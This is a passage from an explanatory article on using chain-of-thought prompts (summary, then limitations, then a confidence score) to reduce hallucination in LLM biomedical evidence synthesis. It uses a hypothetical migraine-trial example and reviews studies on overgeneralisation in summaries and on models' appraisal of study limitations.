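# Chain-of-thought prompting as a safeguard against hallucination in biomedical evidence synthesis, and its limits

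## The three-step prompt and the errors it is meant to prevent

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. Biomedical researchers who use language models to summarise studies often ask the model to summarise the evidence, then list risks and limitations, then score how much confidence the conclusion deserves. They hope the model will make fewer unsupported claims if it works in this order.

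### Evidence synthesis and where language models come in

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining the studies that bear on a question. Its best-known product is the systematic review, in which researchers fix their methods in advance and report each step so that others can check it. Yarar, Addis and colleagues, for example, registered a protocol, searched seven databases and retrieved 449 records for *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026). After removing 63 duplicates, they screened 386 titles and abstracts, read 69 papers in full and kept 42, with two people screening independently at each stage. They then graded the included papers for risk of bias and for certainty of evidence, which is how far readers can trust a body of studies to show the true effect.

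Yarar and colleagues remark that people have talked about automating this work for two decades, with little to show for it. Language models have at least changed how much of it people try to automate. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* (2026) cites a scoping review that found applications at most stages of a review but very few fully validated tools. In screening, the models caught between about 46% and 98% of eligible studies, depending on the prompt, the dataset and the set-up.

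Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for reviews, issued a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* in November 2025. It allows review authors to use AI if they can show that rigour does not suffer, keep a human overseeing the work, and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. According to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*, Cochrane has since picked two tools from 48 submissions for its own trial and says that taking part does not amount to an endorsement.

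The three-step prompt is used when someone already has the studies and wants to know what they show together. A model can answer from its training data, which stops at a cutoff date, or from documents found by a search, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *From reviews to real-time* (2026), an article on evidence in dentistry, calls this distinction crucial for evidence synthesis. This distinction also determines what counts as an error, because only retrieval-augmented generation gives a checker a fixed set of sources to compare with the summary.

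### Four errors in one short summary

Some definitions of hallucination are broader than others. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) separates output that contradicts real-world facts from output that departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text. It further divides departures from the text into statements that contradict the text and statements that the text can neither confirm nor refute.

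In evidence synthesis, hallucination is best defined as output that is false, invented or unsupported by the evidence it is meant to report. Hallucinations are counted as unsupported claims, which are single statements in a summary that the supplied sources do not back. A true claim can therefore still count as an error, because a reader who checks the sources will find no support for it.

To illustrate the errors, suppose that researchers have run three trials of a new migraine drug, all in adults aged 18 to 50. Later sections also use this example.

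| Trial | Patients | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | Drug against placebo | 1.8 fewer migraine days a month than placebo (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7) |
| B | 60 | Drug against placebo | 0.4 fewer migraine days a month than placebo (95% interval −1.0 to 1.8) |
| C | 180 | Uncontrolled extension: everyone takes the drug | 2 serious liver events |

The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data. In trial A the whole range lies on the side of benefit. In trial B it runs from one extra migraine day a month to 1.8 fewer, so the trial cannot distinguish a benefit from no effect. Trial B does not show that the drug fails either, because its range includes the effect in trial A. Combining the two in the usual way, with each estimate weighted by its precision, gives about 1.4 fewer days a month (0.6 to 2.1). Trial C has no placebo group, so it cannot show whether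 the drug caused the liver events, but a prescriber would still want to know that there were two in 180.

Now suppose that a model, asked to summarise the three trials, produces this:

> (1) In the largest trial, patients on the drug had 1.8 fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo. (2) A second trial also showed a clear reduction. (3) A later trial in 412 patients confirmed that the benefit lasts for a year. (4) The drug is an effective option for people with frequent migraine.

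Sentence 1 is correct. Sentence 2 contradicts its source, since trial B showed no clear reduction.

Sentence 3 is invented, because there is no trial with 412 patients. In real summaries, this error often takes the form of a made-up citation. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (Spencer, 2026) gives the examples of a model citing a non-existent study and a model crediting a real finding to the wrong source. A program can catch many made-up citations by looking each one up. When Spencer did this, 3.6% of the model's citations matched none of the retrieved papers. The same lookup would miss the error in sentence 2, because trial B exists and the sentence misstates only its result.

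Sentence 4 is an overgeneralisation, meaning that its conclusion is broader than the source's. The trials enrolled adults aged 18 to 50, but "people with frequent migraine" also includes teenagers and seventy-year-olds. The sentence doesn't look odd, and a busy reader could easily write it too.

The fourth error is the omission of the liver events. Strictly, an omission is not a hallucination, because it makes no claim. Checking each sentence of the summary against the trials will not reveal it. To find it, the checker has to start from the trials and see whether each important fact appears in the summary.

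### How earlier text affects later text

The case for asking a language model to work in steps rests on how it produces text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

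Write *x* for the instructions and trial reports, *s* for the summary, *r* for the list of risks and *c* for the confidence score. If the model writes them in that order, then

$$P(s, r, c \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\; P(r \mid x, s)\; P(c \mid x, s, r).$$

The score depends on both the trial reports and what the model has already written about them, so the earlier steps might help. If the model has just written that trial B's interval includes zero, that fact is stated explicitly just before the score. Errors can carry forward in the same way. Once the model has written sentence 2 of the bad summary, "a clear reduction" is part of the input to the list of risks, and nothing in the formula marks it as less reliable than the trial report it misstates. The formula also doesn't specify how strong the dependence is, so the probabilities for *c* might hardly change whatever *s* and *r* contain.

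Chain-of-thought prompting got its name and its first evidence from work on mathematics problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before a word problem, each with the reasoning written out before the answer. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems. It did not help small models, and on single-step problems scores changed little or fell. Wei, Wang and colleagues suggested that the steps let a model spend more computation on harder problems and show people how it might have reached its answer, but they cautioned that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer.

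In one of their control experiments, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning, so extra length alone did not cause the gain. In another, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, and the gain disappeared again. This argues for putting the score last in a three-step prompt, because a score written first cannot draw on a list of limitations the model has not yet written.

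A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and added only "Let's think step by step". They called the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to get an answer by feeding that reasoning back in with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With one of OpenAI's models of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It did not improve on two tests of commonsense knowledge. All of these tests used questions with one short correct answer, and the prompt helped when reaching that answer took several dependent steps. Summarizing three migraine trials faithfully is a different kind of task, because the difficulty lies less in chaining deductions than in avoiding overstatement and omissions. The early results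 therefore give a reason to try the method on evidence summaries, but little reason to be sure that it works there.

The models in those experiments wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. Since 2022, developers have also built reasoning models, which they train to produce a reasoning trace (the intermediate text before or alongside an answer) without being asked. Arpini and colleagues (2026) point out that these are still text-generating language models, that the built-in steps tend to make their responses more accurate, and that the same prompt can still produce different responses on different runs. With such a model, a three-step prompt specifies what the visible answer must contain, after the model has already written a trace of its own. The relevant comparison is therefore now between three prescribed steps and a plain request, rather than between steps and no steps, because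 the model will reason either way.

### A sample prompt and the reasons for its steps

For the migraine trials, a three-step prompt might read:

> Use only the trial reports below. Do not add facts from any other source.
>
> Step 1. Evidence summary. For each trial, state the design, the number and age range of the patients, the comparison, and the main result with its 95% interval. After each claim, give the letter of the trial it comes from.
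>
> Step 2. Risks and limitations. List harms, small samples, missing comparison groups, conflicting results, and kinds of patient that the trials did not include. Give the trial letter for each point. If a trial report does not cover something, write "not reported".
>
> Step 3. Confidence score. Taking steps 1 and 2 together, give a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly these trials support the conclusion that the drug reduces migraine days in adults aged 18 to 50. Explain the score in one sentence.
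>
> [Reports of trials A, B and C]

The usual reason for step 1 is grounding. If a model has to state each trial's result before drawing a conclusion, the relevant facts are in its recent text, and a person can check them one by one. Some pipelines require a link to the source. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system for turning studies into clinical recommendations in which a reader must be able to trace every factual claim to a specific PMID, the identifier of a paper in the PubMed database.

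Step 2 is meant to prevent one-sided summaries. Without it, a model can write a fluent, favourable summary that omits the liver events. A heading for harms would make that omission easier to notice. Requests of this kind are common. Medical librarians at an academic health centre ask LLMs to comment, where possible, on the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence (*Appendix D. Prompt for Submitting the Questions to the LLMs*). The prompt in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a benchmark study, is more specific and lists weaknesses to look for, including risk of bias, imprecision and inconsistency.

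People with several hundred summaries cannot check them all with equal care, so they add step 3 in the hope that its score will show which to check first.

The closest published match to the whole sequence is in *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (Wei, Day and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes DrugKLM, a system built mainly at the US National Institutes of Health to find new uses for existing drugs. For each drug-disease pair, it gathers literature snippets, drug-label text and links from a database of biological relationships. A language model then summarises the supporting evidence, identifies risks and limitations such as toxicity or conflicting findings, and assigns a confidence score. The stated purpose is to improve interpretability and "mitigate hallucination risks".

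Their evaluation, however, measures how many known treatments the system recovers and how well its scores agree with patient survival data, clinical-trial records and expert judgement. It does not count unsupported claims. They found that the scores tracked survival less well when they replaced the stepwise procedure with set points for each type of evidence. But they also told the model not to reconcile conflicting evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing the steps.

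Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, used a longer questionnaire with the same basic structure. Four reasoning models read 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. For each paper, they summarised the contents, answered questions about its limitations, and rated the strength of its evidence from 1 to 5. The team cites chain-of-thought prompting as one reason for the format, although it also set the models' built-in reasoning to the highest level.

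The final score means something different in each pipeline. In DrugKLM, it represents how strong the case is for a new use of a drug. Wang, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models*, also ask for a summary and a confidence score, but their score represents how relevant a biological pathway is to the user's study. Spencer has the model rate each finding low, medium or high according to how explicitly the text supports it. Only Spencer's rating directly concerns source support, the agreement between a claim and the document it comes from. A summary can contain many mistakes and still get a high score in the other two pipelines.

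### What has to be true for the prompt to work

The prompt reduces errors only if three assumptions hold, and each can fail independently.

1. The steps change the answer. If the model would have written the same conclusion without them, the list of limitations is a decoration on a finished product. Readers may also take the steps for a record of how the model reached its conclusion, which is a separate matter and needs separate evidence.

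2. The model can detect its own errors. The model that wrote "a second trial also showed a clear reduction" is the one that now has to list conflicting results, with its own sentence in front of it. It may go back to the report of trial B and notice the conflict, or it may carry on from what it wrote. There is some reason for worry here, since Kokkas and colleagues found that appraising methods and spotting contradictions within papers were the models' most persistent weaknesses, and step 2 calls on both skills.

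3. The score tracks the errors. It should fall when a summary contains unsupported claims or leaves out something important. A model could instead base the number on how favourable the trials sound, or on what scores usually look like in text of this kind.

Kim and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting can lower rates of medical hallucination, though a non-trivial number remain. This is encouraging but does not show which of these assumptions held. The migraine trials offer a simple way to check the third, which is to have the model complete steps 2 and 3 for both the bad summary and a corrected one. If it gives both a score of 85, the score does not help a reader decide which summary to read more carefully.

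## Step one: summarising the evidence

An instruction such as "summarise the evidence" is looser than step 1 of the sample prompt. The person writing the prompt still has to decide whether the model may draw on its memory, whether it is given abstracts or full texts, whether it writes prose or fills in a table, and whether it must quote a source before paraphrasing it.

### Supplied documents or memory

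If the migraine trials were published after a model's training cutoff, a model answering from memory has no specific information about them and may invent something like the trial of 412 patients. Even when the model recalls a trial correctly, a reader has to find the report to confirm it, and could have given the model that report to begin with.

The model's memory can still be useful, because its training data may include papers showing that related drugs damaged the liver, which none of the three trial reports would mention. A reviewer would want to know about that, but should ask for it in a separate request so that it does not get mixed with the trial results.

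Giving a model text to work from reduces unsupported claims but does not eliminate them. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested summaries of patient records. A more restrictive prompt lowered the rate of unfaithful statements from 0.242 to 0.188, and adding retrieved documents lowered it to 0.178. Omissions fell less. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) found that unsupported claims were the main failure in 1,800 summaries of registered clinical trials, and that retrieval improved an automated faithfulness score only slightly.

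Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, applied a strict version of the rule in a search for existing drugs that might treat Alzheimer's disease. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 2,330 abstracts one at a time and told it to judge only from the text provided. The model labelled the evidence in each abstract as positive, neutral or negative for the drug. It seems to have kept to the text fairly well. For example, it often labelled abstracts about memantine, an established Alzheimer's drug, as neutral when they covered topics such as its chemical synthesis.

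The team then checked 50 randomly chosen labels by hand, and experts agreed with 41 of them (82%). They found no fabrications, meaning cases where the model presented a clearly negative or unrelated abstract as supporting the drug. Li and colleagues describe all the disagreements as cautious, with the model choosing "neutral" where the experts saw weak positive evidence. But their discussion also mentions cases where the model chose "negative" for abstracts that stated no relationship at all.

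Finding no fabrications in 50 labels leaves room for some in the rest. If a share *p* of all the labels were fabricated, a random sample of 50 would contain none with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit cannot rule out at the usual standard:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

So the true rate could still be about 6%, or roughly 135 of the 2,330 abstracts. To lower that upper limit to 1%, Li and colleagues would have needed to check about 300 labels and find no fabrications. Choosing one of three labels also gives a model much less room to invent things than writing a paragraph does. Since they report no run without the "context-only" instruction, we can't tell from the audit how much the instruction helped.

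### Abstracts or full texts

Li and colleagues worked from abstracts, which are short and easy to collect but tend to state findings more firmly than the rest of a paper. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS 120B read full articles from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the researchers claimed their main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusions. In six of the journals, including *Healthcare* with 2,955 usable articles, the discussion received the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections received similar ratings.

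All eight journals belong to one publisher, and no person checked the ratings. Thelwall defends the lack of human checking by saying that the question was how a language model would read the text. A more important limit is that the model was given the whole article when it rated the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of abstracts encourages overconfidence, but not that a model given only the abstract writes a more confident summary.

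Information missing from abstracts may matter more. Two clinicians scored the 15 drugs that Li and colleagues' pipeline rated most promising, with 16 as the top score. Carmustine, a chemotherapy drug, was on the list because of two abstracts, one positive and one neutral. The clinicians gave it and six other drugs only 3.5 to 6.5 points, for reasons that included safety. Li and colleagues note that safety problems are less evident in abstracts.

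The same thing could easily happen with the migraine drug. The abstract of trial C might describe the drug as "generally well tolerated", with the two serious liver events reported only in a table of harms near the end of the paper. A model given only the abstract could then write a summary that omits the liver events, even though the abstract supports every sentence. Full texts are longer and often paywalled, so a reasonable compromise is to use abstracts to pick the relevant studies, then give the model the methods, results and harms tables of those studies for step 1.

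### How summaries broaden a conclusion

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how models handle a study's conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from eight leading journals, half of them medical and half general science or psychology. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek as of March 2025.

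Two coders marked each original and each summary as having either a restricted or a broad conclusion. A conclusion counted as broad if it did at least one of these things:

- It described a whole category with no number or quantifier. "Adults with migraine benefit from the drug" is broad in this sense, and "most of the 240 patients benefited" is not.
- It put a result in the present tense ("the drug reduces migraine days") rather than the past.
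- It recommended an action ("doctors should consider the drug").

A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed.

One of their examples closely resembles the last sentence of the bad migraine summary. A trial report concluded that in young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It dropped the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and added a general claim of safety.

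Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. But the odds were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3, while none of the three Claude models produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals.

Models also overgeneralised when given full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison did not include Claude, the model family that overgeneralised least in the abstract test.

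### Asking for steps and asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had worked well in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

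Their regression gives a coefficient *B* for each prompt compared with the simple one. Since *B* is a change in the logarithm of the odds, raising *e* to the power *B* gives an odds ratio:

$$\text{step by step: } e^{-0.148} \approx 0.86 \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy: } e^{0.640} \approx 1.90$$

The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall (*p* = 0.587). As with trial B in the migraine example, this does not show that the effect is zero. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.51 to 1.47, so the prompt might have halved the odds of a broad conclusion or raised them by nearly half.

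The accuracy prompt made broad conclusions more common (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26, *p* = 0.020). If half of the summaries drew broad conclusions under the simple prompt, this odds ratio would raise that share to about two thirds.

The averages hide large differences between models. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. For each model, the table shows the number of summaries with a broad conclusion, minus 20.

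| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

With the step-by-step phrase, DeepSeek produced 22 more broad summaries and LLaMA 3.3 produced 13 fewer. By a rough calculation, both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, but Claude's increase of 8 could well be noise. The accuracy prompt did worst for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it did best. A prompt that works with one model may therefore make results worse with another, so anyone who switches models needs to test the prompt again.

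It isn't clear why a request for accuracy would backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who can't help thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they stress that this remains to be tested. A more mundane possibility is that "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which details to keep. A writer could sincerely believe that "the drug is effective for migraine" contains no inaccuracy. An instruction to give the age range and dose is harder to satisfy with such a broad sentence, but their study did not test that kind of instruction.

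Temperature, a setting outside the prompt that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, had a bigger effect. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a model through a programming interface can often set the temperature, but many chat websites don't allow it.

None of this tests the three-step prompt. The step-by-step phrase called for a general way of working and then a summary, but not for a separate list of what each study found, in whom and compared with what. The result is a good reason not to expect much from the words "step by step" alone, but it doesn't show whether a model that has to write down the patients' ages before its conclusion would keep them in the conclusion.

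### How much of this counts as error, and whether it persists

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee compared the wording of each summary with its source but did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They acknowledge this. Grawitch adds that abstracts are unusually guarded, that researchers generalise freely in their own discussion sections, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary.

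This objection is partly right. The study counts changing "reduced" to "reduces" as broadening, which would be harmless for many readers, so the percentages in the table are too high as estimates of how often a summary would mislead someone. But the objection is weaker in evidence synthesis, where readers want to know what the studies support and may treat patients based on it. If the migraine summary drops "aged 18 to 50", a doctor with a 75-year-old patient loses the one detail that would have prompted them to check whether the result applies. The most common change in the study was also the more worrying kind, from a quantified statement to one about a whole category. The four older models rarely added recommendations that the original did not make, doing so in only 3 to 6 of 200 summaries under the simple prompt.

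The models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and there is little evidence on later ones. In the closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. Compared with laypeople, both models rated the conclusions as applying to more people, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as applying to fewer. The team also asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. DeepSeek, like most of the people, preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

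These are ratings and preferences, so a model might still write careful summaries. Grawitch ran the three original prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the summaries did not reliably broaden the conclusions. Grawitch tested only that article and presents the result as an anecdote. The problem may have shrunk in newer models, but anyone relying on that should first count the broad conclusions in a sample of their own summaries.

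### Prose or a table

Reviewers usually record a study under four headings: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. These headings, plus one for the numerical result, work well as table columns for step 1. The main advantage of a table over prose is that a missing detail leaves a visible gap, whereas a reader can easily overlook that a paragraph never mentions the patients' ages.

When filling in a table, a model may put something in a cell that should stay empty. Trial C has no comparison group, but a model might write "placebo" in its "comparator" column because the other two rows contain that word. The prompt should therefore allow "none" and "not reported" as answers.

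Direct evidence that structure helps is weak. In a pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology using seven zero-shot prompts (prompts without worked examples), producing 336 summaries. One prompt asked for sections headed background, objective, methods, results and conclusion. It scored slightly better on average than the bare instruction "Summarise:" (0.576 against 0.545), but the gain did not pass both of their significance tests on any measure. A prompt for a "concise abstract" without sections made the summaries match the meaning of the source less well.

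Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract at the end of the prompt did raise the scores. Oddly, randomly chosen sentences did better than sentences picked for their relevance. Jaaouine and King's scoring method may partly explain these results. They used automatic measures of how closely a summary's words or meaning match the abstract, with no human check, and the clearest gains were in word overlap. Repeating a sentence may simply lead a model to copy more from the abstract.

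Word overlap is also a poor guide to the errors that matter here. Suppose the report of trial B says "The drug showed no clear reduction in migraine days", and a summary changes this to "The drug showed a clear reduction in migraine days". Eight of the nine words match, so the summary scores 0.89 on single-word overlap even though it reverses the finding. The pilot therefore gives little evidence either way on whether headings reduce unsupported claims. It also used the headings of an ordinary abstract, which do not require the model to state the population or the comparator. For now, the argument for a table is that it makes errors easier for a person to find.

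### Quotation before paraphrase

The prompt can also require the model to copy the sentence that contains each result before restating it. Anyone can then check the quotation by searching for it in the source, without the judgement needed to check a paraphrase. Copying also puts the exact wording right before the paraphrase. Jaaouine and King's repetition result fits this idea loosely, although in their experiment the researchers inserted the sentences, so the model did not have to find them.

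*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model given a chain-of-thought prompt may quote passages that do not exist in the abstract, and adds that software could check verbatim quotes for this problem. A real quotation can also mislead if the model picks the wrong one. For example, "The drug was generally well tolerated" might appear word for word in the report of trial C but still be a bad choice for a row about harms.

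### The revised step for the migraine trials

With these choices made, step 1 might read:

> For step 1, summarise the evidence using only the trial reports below. Make a table with one row for each main result and each serious harm. Give the trial letter, the number and age range of the patients, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome, and the result with its 95% interval if there is one. In the last column, copy the sentence that reports the result, word for word. Write "none" if there was no comparison group and "not reported" if the information is missing. Below the table, restate each row in one sentence, in the past tense, and include the age range.

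The request for the past tense follows a recommendation by Peters and Chin-Yee, who suggest that developers build it into their systems. A correct answer for the three trials would look like this, with invented wording for the copied sentences:

| Trial | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Result | Copied sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 adults, 18 to 50 | The drug | Placebo | Migraine days a month | 1.8 fewer (0.9 to 2.7) | "Patients on the drug had 1.8 fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo (0.9 to 2.7)." |
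| B | 60 adults, 18 to 50 | The drug | Placebo | Migraine days a month | 0.4 fewer (−1.0 to 1.8) | "The difference from placebo was 0.4 days a month (−1.0 to 1.8)." |
| C | 180 adults, 18 to 50 | The drug | None | Serious liver events | 2 patients | "Two patients had serious liver events." |

Each error in the bad summary would be easier to spot. The "clear reduction" in the second trial conflicts with an interval that includes zero, the trial of 412 patients has no row, and the liver events have their own row. The overgeneralisation is the error most likely to remain, because a model can fill in "18 to 50" three times and still conclude that "the drug is effective for people with frequent migraine". A reader with time for only one check should compare the final conclusion with the population column.

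## Step two: listing risks and limitations

An instruction to list risks and limitations can mean three things: reporting the limitations that a study's authors state, looking for flaws they don't mention, or looking for mistakes in the summary the model has just written. Step 2 of the sample prompt is mainly about flaws in the studies and doesn't include an instruction for the model to check its own summary.

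### Three weaknesses and how to check them

The migraine trials give an example of each, with invented wording for the authors' statement:

| What the model lists | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A limitation the authors state | "Without a placebo group, we cannot tell whether the drug caused the liver events" (trial C) | Search for the sentence in the report |
| A flaw in a study | Trial B had only 60 patients, so its interval is too wide to distinguish a benefit from no effect | Ask someone who knows trial methods whether the flaw is real and how much it matters |
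| A mistake in the summary | Sentence 2 says trial B showed a clear reduction, but its interval includes zero | Compare each sentence with the reports, then look in the reports for facts that the summary omits |

A reader can quickly check a stated limitation by searching the report, but authors' own statements are an incomplete guide to a study's flaws. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites a survey in which 27% of biomedical papers mentioned no limitations. Flaws that the model infers are harder to check because no sentence in the paper confirms or rules them out. The prompt should ask the model to label each limitation as stated or inferred, because a reader who sees "small sample" in an unlabelled list can't tell which check it needs.

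### How models compare with experts

Kokkas and colleagues tested how well models find flaws in biomedical studies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, and a smaller model from each company answered 77 questions about each of the 24 papers on the suspected breast cancer virus. Seven experts from one South African university, three per paper, answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. A clinician-scientist trainee answered the rest, including the question about contradictions. A person usually needed more than two hours for one paper.

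Since experts can reasonably differ, the team compared the models with the three experts instead of marking them against a single correct answer. They measured how far the experts agreed, then added a model's answers as if it were a fourth expert. Overall agreement stayed the same with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano but fell with either Gemini model, largely because the Gemini models were too lenient. For example, one paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but the two Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on a set of criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

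The free-text answers are closer to what step 2 requires. The team compared 75 of these answers from each model with the experts' combined answers. They also checked whether the models detected 13 contradictions that people had found in the papers.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that left out a point the experts made | 68 | 64 | 67 | 66 |
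| Answers with a valid point the experts did not make | 51 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Answers with an invented or misread point | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Contradictions found in the full papers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contradictions found in the relevant passages alone | no result | 11 | 12 | 9 |

When asked about limitations, the models tended to repeat the same ones with small changes to fit each paper, whereas the experts tended to raise different points from one another. The models also commented less than the experts on possible errors and missing information, and sometimes failed to mention the sample size. But they caught some key limitations that the experts missed.

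All nine answers with an invented or misread point came from the two questions about methods and limitations. In one answer, GPT-5 Nano said a study lacked appropriate controls and called this a critical flaw, although the study had them. A list of limitations can thus contain hallucinations, which may be easy to miss because criticism sounds careful. GPT-5 Nano made most of these errors even though its overall scores matched the experts', so agreement on scores is weak evidence that a model's criticisms are right.

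The results on contradictions suggest giving the model a few related passages at a time, such as the methods, table of harms and abstract for trial C. However, the team chose passages they knew contained a contradiction, so the test doesn't show how often a model would wrongly flag a sound passage. When given the full papers, GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human reader had missed, but it also invented or misread two.

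Kokkas and colleagues suggest that their structured questionnaire may have kept hallucinations rare. They did not run the models without it, so the study can't show how much it helped.

### Longer lists and better scores

Al Azher and colleagues divided the work among several copies of a model. One extracts the limitations that the authors state, another infers flaws in the methods, a third writes as a peer reviewer, and a fourth draws on related papers. A fifth scores their lists and can send weak ones back for revision, and a sixth merges the lists and labels each item with its source.

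They tested the system on 2,700 machine-learning papers, so the results may not carry over to medicine. For each paper, they built a reference list from the authors' stated limitations and the comments of human peer reviewers. If the reference list has *m* limitations, the system's coverage is

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{l} S(a_k, b_l),$$

where *S* is 1 if a judging model considers reference limitation *a<sub>k</sub>* and generated limitation *b<sub>l</sub>* similar, and 0 otherwise. In other words, coverage is the share of reference limitations that match at least one item on the generated list.

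With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, coverage rose from 49.4% for a single plain prompt to 64.9% for the full system. Part of this gain came when the system also had access to cited papers. With the original paper alone, three specialised copies of the model reached 57.9%. Meta's Llama 3 8B improved less, from 62.0% to 66.5%.

Adding an item to the list can never lower this score. Suppose the reference list for the migraine trials contains the small size of trial B, the missing placebo group in trial C, the narrow age range, and the conflict between trials A and B. A model that has never seen the trials could write twenty stock limitations, including "small sample", "no control group" and "limited generalisability", and score 75%, while a model that described two of the four precisely would score 50%. Al Azher and colleagues reasonably chose this measure because a valid new criticism might be missing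 from the reference list, but high coverage doesn't show that a list is specific or correct.

Only 37% of the limitations Llama generated matched the reference list. A round of feedback raised this to 45%, but coverage fell from 66% to 54% because the model refined its existing points instead of finding new ones. The feedback also may not distinguish well between stronger and weaker lists. When GPT-4o mini judged lists without seeing the reference limitations, it gave nearly identical scores to every version of the system.

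### Self-critique

Self-critique applies the same idea to the model's own summary. In its basic form, it has three steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A second prompt returns the answer to the model and asks it to look for problems.
3. The model writes a new answer using its criticism.

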